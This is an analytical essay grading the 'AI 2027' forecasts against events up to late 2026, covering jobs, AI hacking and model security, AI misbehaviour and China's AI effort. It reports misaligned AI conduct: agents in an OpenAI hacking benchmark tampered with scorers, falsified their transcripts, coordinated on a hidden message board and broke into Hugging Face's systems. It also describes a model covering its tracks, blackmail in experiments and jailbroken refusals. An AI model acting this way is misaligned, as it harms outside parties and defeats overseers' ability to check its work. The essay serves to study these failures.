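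Even the narrower version wouldn't make junior engineers unnecessary, because employers also pay for things people learn at work. The Stanford team found that entry-level employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely more on formal, written knowledge, and that employment of older workers grew faster in occupations that rely more on experience. Both patterns fit the scenario's reasoning, but the first was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for the share of graduates.

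### More code, little more software

If AI lets each programmer produce more, firms may need fewer of them. How many fewer depends on how much of the extra code becomes software people want. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, across three generations of tools, from programs that complete a line of code to agents that work alone. It compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, because many current "non-users" may be using AI privately.

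| Output | Level with all three kinds of tool (1 = without them) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Most of the gain disappears before release, much as Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code overstated its engineers' productivity. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the people who must still review the code and prepare it for users. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version with a single stage and equal weights, let C be the amount of code and R the amount of human review, both starting at 1. Then

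output = (½C⁻³ + ½R⁻³)^(−1/3).

Doubling the code raises output by 21%. Unlimited code raises it by only 26% if the amount of review stays the same.

This bottleneck should support demand for people who can judge code, and it is an economic reason to expect high pay for managing AIs. It helps juniors less because they lack the experience to review code. They used to gain some of that experience by writing the simple code that AI now produces.

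The effect on programmers' jobs also depends on demand for software. On four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, the researchers found that the number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. Suppose a team can release 30% more software with the same staff. If customers want 30% more, the firm can keep everyone, but if they want no more than before, it needs 23% fewer people. The app figures are closer to the second case. But they leave out software that companies write for their own use, and demand for that may be growing faster.

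### Grades in early December

| Claim for late 2026 | Grade | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes some jobs and creates others | Probably right | Hiring at similar firms, some of which received AI tools earlier for reasons unrelated to their growth |
| Turmoil for junior software engineers | Right about the market; AI's share of the blame is disputed | Payrolls for young developers to the end of 2026, with remote and office-based teams separated |
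| AI can do everything a computer science degree teaches | Open; probably wrong if taken literally | Blind marking of AI's work on every exam and project in a full degree |
| High pay for managing teams of AIs | Open; no sign of it in base pay | Total pay, including bonuses and shares, of engineers who supervise agents and similar engineers who don't |
| A model as useful as Agent-1 at a tenth of the price | Open | Cost per completed task of a cheap model that matches the best one of early 2026 |

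The scenario deserves only modest credit for predicting the turmoil, since junior hiring was already declining when it was written. The price forecast was not bold either. According to one of the scenario's footnotes, the price of a given level of AI capability was falling about 50-fold a year, and at that rate a tenfold drop takes seven months. A cheaper model may spread the effects on jobs further, but the gap for young workers was widening long before late 2026.

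The Stanford data stop in June, so they cover none of the period the chapter describes. Figures for the autumn, when they appear, will be harder to interpret, because higher interest rates and November's fall in technology shares could also have made firms hire fewer juniors.

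## Hacking ability, stolen models and state cyber operations

In *AI 2027*, the training that teaches Agent-1 to write code and browse the web also makes it a good hacker by late 2025. OpenBrain's security rises from level 2 on a five-level scale in early 2026 to level 3 by the middle of the year. In January 2027 the company decides not to release Agent-2. A month later, China steals Agent-2's weights.

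The claims about Agent-1 and level 3 are now due for scoring. Some graders have also compared the claims for 2027 with real events, especially Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to withhold Claude Mythos Preview from the public.

### RAND's five security levels

The scale comes from RAND (2024), a research organisation that interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and in government, about protecting model weights. Each level represents the strongest attacker a company can withstand. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, lists what those attackers can spend.

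| Level | Strongest attacker the company can withstand | Attacker's resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 and several days |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a low-priority attack | $10,000 and several weeks |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and disgruntled employees | $1 million, several months, about 10 professionals |
| 4 | State agencies on a routine operation | $10 million, a year, about 100 people |
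| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | $1 billion, several years, about 1,000 people |

Dean made the definition more precise. A company is at a given level if it has a 95% chance of defeating such an attacker's attempt to copy its best model's weights in under two months. That still leaves a 5% chance of failure per attempt. If ten separate groups tried, the chance that at least one would succeed is

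1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%.

RAND focused on weights because having them spares a thief much of the work of building a model. Rebuilding GPT-4 from scratch would have required a reported $78 million of computing, plus the training data and methods. A thief with the weights needs only enough chips to run the model and a description of its architecture, which the weights may reveal.

The size of a model's weights gives some protection against theft. Dean expected the best model's weights to fill 8 terabytes by December 2026. Copying that much in two months takes a steady 12 megabits per second, which is slower than many home internet connections. He therefore thought the main challenge at level 3 was restricting fast connections out of the data centres.

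### A good hacker by late 2025

Cybench consists of 40 problems from professional hacking competitions. Dean forecast that OpenBrain's best internal model would solve 80% of them by December 2025, and the best public score at the end of that year was 82%. The match may be slightly less close than it looks, because Dean allowed ten submissions per problem and required the AI to cost no more than a human, and public scores don't necessarily follow those rules.

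A real espionage campaign also supports the forecast. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The group broke into a few of them. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored it. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting login details that didn't work and presenting public information as secret.

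Programmers use the same product for ordinary work, so the campaign fits the scenario's idea that a model trained to code can also hack. But the account comes from a single company, which didn't name the victims. The 80–90% figure is also a poor measure of skill, because the 10–20% left to people may have included the hardest decisions.

The scenario was less accurate about how a foreign state would benefit. In the scenario's late 2025, OpenBrain assures the government that Agent-1 will refuse malicious requests, and Chinese intelligence concentrates on stealing secrets and, later, weights. GTG-1002 got past Claude's refusals and used the model as a customer would, so it didn't need to steal anything from Anthropic.

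### Mythos and its 40 users

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and reported that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mythos also showed that an attacker could exploit some of the flaws. As FutureSearch pointed out, Anthropic's testers wrote that these abilities had "emerged as a downstream consequence" of general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. This is very close to the scenario's explanation of Agent-1's hacking ability.

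Anthropic gave access to roughly 40 organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had similar tools. This also limited what outsiders could verify, since nobody can safely publish details of unrepaired flaws.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, independently tested Mythos on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no defenders watching for intruders, so the result doesn't show that Mythos could complete such an attack against a well-defended company.

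### Was Mythos a year early?

The 53-prediction tracker rated Mythos almost a year ahead of schedule by comparing it with Agent-2. Mythos was a few months late compared with Agent-1, though GTG-1002 had already shown a weaker form of that hacking ability on schedule.

The best argument for comparing Mythos with Agent-2 is hacking skill. When OpenBrain presents Agent-2 to the government in February 2027, the model is only a little worse than the best human hackers, and thousands of copies can work at once. Mythos found flaws that experts had missed for decades, so it may have reached a similar standard at finding flaws ten months sooner.

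Dean's supplement allows a rough check on hacking as a whole. He defined a model's hacking horizon as how long a top team of five needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. His forecast for OpenBrain rises from 50 minutes in December 2025 to five hours in December 2026. At a constant growth rate, the horizon would be about an hour and a half in April 2026, or 7.5 hours of labour across the team.

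AISI's result can be put on the same scale with the type of curve METR uses. If Mythos has a 30% chance of success on a task that takes 20 hours, its 50% horizon h is

h = 20 / (0.7/0.3)^(1/k),

where k is the steepness of the curve. With k between 0.6 and 1, h is between five and nine hours of labour, a range that includes Dean's 7.5. One simulated network is far too little to establish a horizon, and an hour of one expert's time isn't equivalent to 12 minutes from a team of five. Still, the calculation suggests that Mythos was roughly on schedule.

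Anthropic decided to withhold Mythos about nine months before OpenBrain decides to withhold Agent-2 in the scenario. FutureSearch considered this a match, but the two companies behaved differently. OpenBrain tells the public nothing about Agent-2's abilities, and the scenario puts its claim to be acting "responsibly" in quotation marks because the company really wants to concentrate on its own research. Anthropic published its findings and shared the model with other companies, including competitors.

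"A year early" is therefore a fair description, give or take a few months, of a company holding back a model because it is good at hacking, but not of hacking ability in general.

Mythos looked like the first of a new generation of much larger models, according to the newsletter *Monday AI Radar 21*. If so, its hacking skill may come as much from its size as from practice at coding, though the scenario's forecast would be right about the result either way.

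### Astra's Critical rating

OpenAI rates its models' hacking ability under its own safety framework. In February 2026, as a precaution, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High", its first launch at that level. On 1 September it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical", the highest level. Under the framework, a Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a broad goal.

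That definition is at least as demanding as the scenario's description of Agent-2, and OpenAI applied it five months before OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to officials in the scenario. But the rating is OpenAI's own judgement, and a cautious company may classify a model as Critical before proving that it fully meets the definition.

In April, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that evaluated Mythos, said competitors could develop similar abilities within six to eighteen months. OpenAI announced Astra's Critical rating less than five months later. The rating suggests that Anthropic's lead was at the short end of Graham's range or shorter, but it doesn't prove that Astra had caught up with Mythos, because the two companies used different tests.

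According to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #181*, OpenAI's Astra was still on course for a wide release after the rating. The rollout began on 3 September. The public version of the model refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI gave only a small group of testers access to its full abilities.

In the scenario, OpenBrain doesn't make this compromise with Agent-2 but keeps it internal. Selling a dangerous model with some abilities blocked lets a company earn money from it and the public see roughly how good it is. But its safety depends on the blocks working, and GTG-1002 had got past Claude's a year earlier. Companies also make these decisions case by case. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the standards for access to the best models as fragmented and ad hoc, with governments trying to regain some control.

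### Whether companies reached level 3

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues judged that Anthropic and OpenAI did not deserve a level 3 rating on RAND's security scale, so the scenario had been too optimistic about security. They gave the lower rating because neither company was secure against current AI agents, some of which had broken out of test environments that summer. RAND's scale doesn't mention AI agents, but level 3 includes protection against disgruntled employees, and an agent working inside a company's systems has much in common with an employee.

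The authors added that the companies might do better if only the security of weights counted. That qualification matters more than they suggested, because Dean had forecast the security of weights separately from that of algorithmic secrets, the methods a company uses to build its models. He predicted that in December 2026 OpenBrain would be at level 3 for weights but only level 2 for secrets. An agent can escape from a test without gaining access to the weights, so the forecast for weights may still be right.

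*Closing the AI Security Gap* takes the opposite view to Lifland and colleagues and puts the leading companies at roughly level 3. It also describes how an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to get into Mythos on the day Anthropic began the model's limited release. Using a model is different from taking its weights, so the incident is stronger evidence of weak control over who uses Anthropic's models than of weak protection of the weights.

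Anthropic's "AI Safety Level 3" is a separate standard from RAND's level 3, despite the similar name, and covers the misuse of models as well as the theft of weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced it in May 2025 for Claude Opus 4, more than a year before OpenBrain reaches RAND's level 3. The standard aims to stop most attackers from stealing weights. A company's announcement can show when it adopted a standard, but not whether a team with $1 million would fail to steal the weights 95% of the time.

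Nobody outside the companies can currently settle whether the level 3 claim is true. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that researchers sometimes still stored weights on their own laptops, which would make restrictions on data centres much less useful. The best grade for the claim is "unproven" for weights and "probably not reached" for security as a whole. Neither grade has much bearing on the predicted theft, because in the scenario China steals Agent-2 from a company already at level 3, and stopping a determined state takes level 4 or 5.

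### Secrets that fit in a conversation

Algorithmic secrets are much harder to protect than model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's security levels to these secrets and identified 44 ways they can leak. Some require no hacking, such as a careless conversation or a glimpse of somebody's screen. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so stealing a year of improvements could be equivalent to almost tripling computing power.

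Dean compared stealing 1 kilobyte of secrets with stealing 2 terabytes of weights in a month and concluded that the secrets need about a million times less bandwidth. His figures actually give a factor of two billion. The correction strengthens his argument, since no limit on internet traffic can stop a leak that small.

He expected about 2,000 OpenBrain employees to have broad access to secrets by December 2026, with around 20 of them passing information to China. Outsiders can't check those numbers, but the general forecast of weak protection is plausible. In 2023, before the scenario came out, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained details of its technology.

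Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing information so that few people know everything. At levels 4 and 5, this would mean isolated facilities, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication, all of which would slow research. In early 2026, OpenBrain's security staff make up about 5% of the company but can't introduce policies that might slow research.

### Stolen weights and copied outputs

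There is no documented case of a state stealing the weights of a leading American company's best model. RAND counted one or arguably two leaks of models among the most capable of their time: Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Both leaks came through people or organisations that already had access to the weights, and neither resembled the operation in the scenario.

The lack of a known theft fits the scenario, but it is weak evidence of the scenario's accuracy, because most people would have expected no known theft in any particular 20 months. At a workshop in November 2024, 21 of 27 participants agreed that a state would most likely steal an American company's weights before 2030, a forecast that could easily hold even if no theft happened by February 2027.

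A theft might also stay hidden. In another of Dean's polls, ten participants gave, on average, only a 47% chance that the American government would discover a 2027 theft within a month. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a theft during 2026 was 10% and that half of all such thefts would be public by now. Hearing of none would then lower the chance that one happened only to about 5%.

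However, American companies have accused Chinese ones of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI has made similar accusations against DeepSeek, starting in January 2025, before AI 2027 came out.

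The scenario predicts the theft of a model's weights, not the copying of its outputs. Someone who steals the weights has the whole model, including abilities that its owner has never shown to customers, and can remove its refusals or train it further. Copied outputs are only text, and at an assumed 1,000 words per exchange, 16 million exchanges come to roughly 100 gigabytes, or about 1% of the data that OpenAI is rumoured to have used to train GPT-4. Such text can be unusually valuable because the copier chooses the questions, but the copier still needs a good model of its own and the chips to train it.

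Distillation also works only on models that the copier can use. In the scenario, OpenBrain withholds Agent-2 from customers, so China can't collect its answers and has to steal the file. The February 2027 theft matters because it gives China a model whose abilities the public doesn't know about, and a grader who counted distillation as an early version of that theft would miss this.

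## Misbehaving models, predicted and observed

The takeover in *AI 2027* starts with one of OpenBrain's own models, after earlier models have shown increasingly serious faults. Agent-1, in late 2025, flatters people and hides some failures in staged tests. Agent-2, in January 2027, might be able to survive and copy itself outside the company, though tests don't show whether it would try to.

In spring 2027, Agent-3 is better at covering up failures. It uses statistical tricks to make dull results look exciting and, before its honesty training, sometimes invents data. These incidents later become rarer, but researchers can't tell whether Agent-3 has become more honest or better at lying. By September, Agent-4 deliberately does poor work on safety research that might expose it, and it plans to make its successor loyal to itself.

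### Four kinds of misbehaviour

The grade for this part of the scenario depends on which kind of misbehaviour real models have shown. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a faulty program. A flattering agent praises the programmer's own bad fix. A reward-hacking agent rewrites the tests so that the faulty program passes. A deceptive agent does the same and then reports that it fixed the program. A scheming agent may do the job perfectly to keep people's trust until it can act on a lasting goal of its own.

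Good behaviour is therefore weak evidence against scheming, and crude cheating is weak evidence for it. The scenario makes a similar distinction between Agent-3 and Agent-4. Agent-3 is misaligned "but not adversarially so". It tries to look good to its overseers and gives little thought to long-term goals, whereas Agent-4 knowingly treats OpenBrain as an opponent.

### Cheating and deception in tests

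AI models showed flattery about when the *AI 2027* scenario predicted they would. The anonymous scorecard *AI 2027 vs. Reality* calls it about 11 months early, citing a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 disagreed only 10% of the time under social pressure. But the scorecard compares this result with Agent-2 in January 2027, and the scenario already describes Agent-1 as flattering in late 2025.

Reward hacking was an easy prediction because it had already been observed. An appendix to *AI 2027* mentions an OpenAI training run in which models cheated the grading system and wrote "let's hack" in their reasoning. By 2026, cheating was also making it harder to measure what models could do. For example, METR's time horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR scored the model's cheating.

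An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Rearranging METR's curve gives the 50% horizon from the success rate P on tasks of length t:

h = t × (P / (1 − P))^(1/k).

Suppose a model passes 60% of 16-hour tasks, but cheats on a third of those it passes. With k at 0.6, as for Opus 4.5, its horizon is 31 hours if the cheating counts as success and 8 hours if it counts as failure. A grader could therefore put the same model ahead of a forecast or behind it, depending on how they count cheating.

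There is less evidence of deception, but it is more troubling. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* describes a test in which Claude Mythos came across the answer key on a badly configured machine. Anthropic was testing a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, and the translation showed Mythos working out how to cover its tracks. If the translation was accurate, a model can recognise that it is breaking the rules and carry on. In another test, however, Mythos hacked its way onto the open internet and then posted details of the hack on public websites, which a careful deceiver would be unlikely to do.

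*AI 2027 vs. Reality* matches Agent-4's scheming to staged experiments, in some of which Claude models resorted to blackmail in 84–96% of runs. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. In 2026 its researchers looked for new problems by inventing situations in which an agent's failure could do harm, simulating them and reading the transcripts, and they still found concerning behaviour. This method is good at revealing what a model might do, but the researchers gave only rough estimates of how often such behaviour would occur.

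### Ordinary use in late 2025

Grok's antisemitic posts probably disprove the forecast that ordinary use in late 2025 would produce no incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, though how much users prompted the posts is disputable.

The other candidates don't count against it. The blackmail took place in experiments. GPT-5.1 did misbehave unprompted in ordinary use, in a way its developers didn't intend, but the behavior was harmless. On about 5% of unrelated queries, it silently used a calculator to add 1 and 1, apparently because training had somehow rewarded calculator use.

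The prediction also left out companies' own test environments, and the worst known incident of 2026 began in one. This is not a serious flaw, since the scenario has Agent-4 scheming inside the company, but it means a grader could mark the prediction correct and learn very little about the danger.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to exploit that flaw to retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got in. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible because the flaw couldn't be exploited.

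*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened next from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Its statements that agents "believed" or "wanted" something are based on the agents' written reasoning and actions, which needn't involve any inner experience.

OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they all installed software through Artifactory, an internal package store that let them see traces of each other's activity. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task used Artifactory's cache to set up a message board. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours.

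The agents soon worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, so they could produce the right answer to any task. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag, so they spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, and the agents could have submitted their answers straight away.

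One agent, which had a larger budget than the board's founder, assigned much of the work. Some agents tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, while others tried to tamper with the scorer or their own transcripts. Several gave up their own chance of success to help the rest by setting up "trip-wires" that would send back information about the scorer, then deliberately ending their runs to trigger them.

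The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, grew out of this project. The agents sought records of other ExploitGym runs that might reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Early the next day, it uploaded a malicious dataset that made the company's server return unrelated data. By that afternoon, agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's servers and moving deeper into its systems. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the board took part. Many of their runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish, and Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July.

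Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents' most common motive was to understand the scorer. Some agents were looking for the test's answers, which was the motive given in early reports, including one in Fortune (2026). Many agents already believed their tasks had no legitimate solution.

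The agents also learned to falsify their transcripts by appearing to run one command while running another. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained such substitutions. All the substitutions the investigators found were small, obvious tests, though they couldn't rule out subtler ones. When agents explained why they wanted to alter transcripts, their aim was always to fool the automated scorer. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the same investigation, reports that attempts to deceive people were rare. In a typical example of the worst attempts, an agent proposed a malicious code change under a misleading description.

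These findings are limited because the investigators had six days at OpenAI and left much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. They also studied only agents that had used the message board.

That last restriction affects the most alarming figure in their report. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined the attack, even though agents recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. But these agents were already using a forbidden channel, and at most about 6% of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched ever used the board. Nobody knows how many of the others noticed the board and stayed away.

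### Scheming come early, or a badly run test?

The agents cooperated secretly, falsified transcripts and were willing to end their own runs, which could be cited as evidence that the scenario's later misbehaviour appeared early. In *AI 2027*, individual copies of Agent-4 similarly don't mind being shut down, although the collective tries to preserve itself and gain influence.

The alternative explanation is that OpenAI ran a careless test and was to blame for the result. OpenAI has said that the models were running with reduced safeguards and that an internal research model was mainly responsible. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. OpenAI's technical report lists unexpected communication between agents in May and an outage the agents caused in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed some of the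 warnings and failed to act on others. A Hugging Face employee who studied the attack told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", but was finding out what it could do.

Poor containment let the agents attack Hugging Face, but it doesn't explain why they did so after recognising that they shouldn't. OpenAI itself concluded that alignment had failed as much as security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has also described agents escaping their test environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

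Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post rejected the defence that the agents were only doing their task. He argued that misalignment was always going to look like this. *AI 2027* had predicted that training agents to complete tasks would give them a drive to succeed by almost any means, and the attack is a very good example of that. He is defending his own scenario, but his point is fair.

However, the scenario needs another step. Its appendix describes how aims that help with a task, such as gaining information or resources, could gradually become goals in their own right, which an agent would pursue even when they no longer helped with the task. The investigators published no evidence that this had happened. Alexander also conceded that the incident wasn't surprising, since models had cheated on tests for years and had recently become excellent hackers. Someone who knew both facts could have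 expected such an attack without believing anything else in *AI 2027*.

| | Agent-3 | Hugging Face attackers | Agent-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main aim | To look good to its overseers | To pass an automated test | To make its successor loyal to Agent-4 |
| Main target of deception | Researchers and users | The scorer | Researchers and the AIs that monitor it |
| Attitude to escape | Does mostly as it is told | Broke out and attacked another company | Stays put, because escape might expose it |
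| Goals that outlast the task | Little thought given to them | No evidence found | Yes |

The attackers' motives resemble Agent-3's much more than Agent-4's. The attackers falsified their actions but left their reasoning unaltered, where anyone with the full transcripts could read it. An agent hiding a long-term plan from people would hardly do that. Agent-4 would also have seen no point in attacking an outside company and drawing attention to itself.

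Deception in pursuit of a high score, roughly like Agent-3's, is best graded as arriving about eight months early and doing more damage than the scenario expected. Scheming like Agent-4's has not been observed. Agent-2's ability to survive on its own hasn't been shown either, because the attackers did not escape notice for long and, as far as the investigation shows, did not set up lasting copies of themselves elsewhere.

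This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the agents' methods for fooling a scorer could also fool a person reading the same transcripts. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) also reports that researchers warn better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

### Evidence that would separate the two readings

The investigation's agreed scope excluded the questions that matter most here: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced it. METR has called on AI companies to log such incidents and to have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers, to find out what motivated the behaviour and where those motives came from.

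OpenAI could repeat the test in a properly sealed copy of the environment and tell the agents that any correct flag will be accepted. Agents that wanted only to pass should submit their flags and stop. If they kept collecting credentials and access after their scores were safe, that would suggest a goal beyond the test. A version in which every task is possible would show how much of the cheating came from giving agents work they couldn't do honestly.

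Another test would let agents influence how OpenAI trains a later model, but only by failing their current task. If agents repeatedly chose to do so, and for the same purpose in unrelated kinds of work, that would be strong evidence of scheming. Sacrificing their own scores wouldn't be enough evidence by itself, because the July agents did that to help other agents cheat.

Researchers could also train two otherwise similar models, one in environments that never reward cheating. If only the other model attacked outside systems, its rewards would probably be the cause, and developers would know what to fix. They still wouldn't know whether the habit had become a lasting goal.

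When a model can tell that it is being tested, a passing result is hard to interpret. In the scenario, Agent-4 recognises its safety tests because they are shorter and simpler than its daily work, and it passes them by behaving well. A real model that was scheming might do the same. Examining the model's internals could help, as it did with Mythos, but in the scenario warning signals about deception can be false alarms, especially in a model whose job includes research on deception.

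Such experiments may not yet be possible on the main model behind the July attack. The investigators couldn't run it, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers had no access to it either.

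## China's AI effort and the export controls

In *AI 2027*, competition with China is the main argument for keeping Agent-4 in use. When OpenBrain's safety researchers want to stop using it, China's DeepCent is only two months behind, and a pause could give China the lead. China gets that close by stealing Agent-2 and merging its companies' research. The merging begins in the mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up".

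In that chapter, the General Secretary, who has long preferred factories to software, commits fully to the AI race. His government makes the companies share their research under DeepCent. It also builds a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant for DeepCent's new data centre.

| Claim for mid-2026 | Grade in early December |
|---|---|
| China has about 12% of the world's AI compute | Right, as far as anyone can measure |
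| Chinese models are about six months behind | Right |
| Beijing commits fully to the race for AGI | Probably wrong, though "fully" is hard to test |
| Companies share their research under DeepCent | Open; no public sign of it |
| Almost half of national compute works for one group | Probably wrong |
| Over 80% of new chips go to a central zone at Tianwan | Almost certainly wrong |

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues reached a similar verdict, calling the chapter more of a miss than the one before it. They wrote that they aren't China experts but would probably have heard if the Communist Party had merged the country's AI projects and made chips a top priority. They still considered the six-month lag basically right and the 12% figure reasonable.

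The two correct claims describe China's position before it "wakes up" in the scenario, and little had to change after April 2025 for them to come true. A month after the scenario came out, the security company Recorded Future (2025) estimated that Chinese models lagged by three to six months. The claims that failed were about new events.

### What a merger would change

The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, which defends the scenario against readers who thought it underrated China, put DeepSeek's share of the world's advanced chips at barely 1%. Pooling half of China's 12% share would give DeepCent 6%. Dean expected the leading American company to use about 14% while training Agent-2. The merger would therefore reduce that company's share from about 14 times that of its strongest Chinese rival to a little over twice.

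The AI Futures Project thought that assuming rapid centralisation was generous to China, and expected a wider American lead without it. If that centralisation never happens, OpenBrain's committee has less reason to fear China in 2027. The committee might still fear American rivals, since the leading American companies have been much closer to one another than the scenario assumed.

Publicly visible Chinese policy looks quite different from the scenario. *From "Digital Foundations" to "AI Everywhere"* (Kong and Li, 2026) ties it to spreading AI through the whole economy and raising productivity. JPMorganChase describes China as betting on wide adoption and on putting AI into physical systems, while America bets on having the most capable models. China's approach, as described there, is close to the preference for manufacturing that the scenario's General Secretary gives up.

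China's AI hardware is scattered too, whereas the scenario's summary puts millions of chips in the central zone. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, describes a government-led building programme spread across regions. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* described the supply of Chinese-made chips in 2025 as split among many developers and prone to defects. Huawei compensates for weaker chips by linking more of them, up to 8,192 in its Atlas 950 system, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*.

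### Could Beijing hide it?

A secret merger is possible, but some parts would be much harder to hide than others. In the scenario, China adds 1.5 million H100-equivalents in the year to mid-2026. If 80% of those went to one site, the 1.2 million H100-equivalents there would draw more than 0.8 gigawatts, using Dean's figure of 700 watts each. Chinese chips are less efficient, so the real figure would be higher. Satellites could see the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines for a site that size, and *AI 2027* says major data centres are hard to miss. Alibaba, Tencent and other cloud companies would also have far fewer new chips to rent out.

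Sharing research leaves fewer traces. According to a footnote in the scenario, the companies at first exchange only ideas while they finish their existing work, and start sharing weights and data centres later in the year. Outsiders might notice researchers moving, companies publishing less, or the same unpublished method appearing in several companies' models. A shared method would be weak evidence, though, because companies constantly pick up one another's methods anyway.

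As with an undiscovered theft of weights, how much the silence proves depends on the chance that outsiders would have noticed. Let p be the probability someone gave to an event beforehand and d the chance that it would be public by now if it had happened. After hearing nothing, the probability should be

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a predicted development has a 30% probability of having happened before we look for evidence. If it had a 90% chance of being detected, as a giant data centre might, finding no evidence lowers that probability to 4%. If it had a 30% chance of being detected, as a quiet exchange of ideas might, the probability drops only to 23%. The lack of evidence is therefore enough to grade the central zone as a miss, but not the research sharing.

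FutureSearch treated the lack of news as evidence against China having a major role in what happens next, though it acknowledged that outsiders might not know. That inference goes a little too far, because a country can matter a great deal without merging its companies, and China's models did keep up.

The merger could also just be late. Under Lifland's rule that dates refer to the end of a period, mid-2026 means the end of August, about 17 months after publication. At 75% of the scenario's pace, it would take almost 23 months to reach the events of that chapter, which puts them in late February 2027. If there is still no sign of a central zone by spring 2027, the slower pace will no longer be a good explanation.

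### Four months or seven

Lifland and colleagues based their verdict on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which showed a gap of about seven months. Epoch AI has estimated that open models in general lag by about four months, and the UK AI Security Institute estimates a lag of four to seven months on hacking tasks.

These figures are compatible because they compare different things. An estimate for open models, whose weights anyone can download, can include American models and excludes closed Chinese ones. A lag on hacking tasks covers one skill, and a company can be further behind in some skills than in others. Recorded Future used Elo rankings, which are usually based on which of two answers people prefer, and a company may find it easier to match its rivals at pleasing people than at difficult tasks. The gap also depends on the date, because American releases widen it and Chinese releases narrow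 it.

All of these estimates leave out unreleased models, but AI 2027 compares DeepCent with OpenBrain's best unreleased models. When DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's o1 about a month after o1's release, AI 2027 argued in a footnote that the true gap was wider because OpenAI had probably had a comparable model for months. The real lag in late 2026 is probably longer than seven months for the same reason, since Anthropic had three unreleased models by October.

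A lag in months can also hide a growing gap in ability. The simplest conversion is

lag = gap in points / points the leader gains per year.

In August the leader was gaining about 15 points a year on the index, so a seven-month lag corresponds to about 9 points. Suppose American progress then doubled to 30 points a year, much as METR found at Anthropic, while Chinese progress stayed at 15. A year later the gap would be 24 points. The American leader would have passed the Chinese score nine and a half months earlier, up from seven, but China would need 19 months to reach the American level at its own speed.

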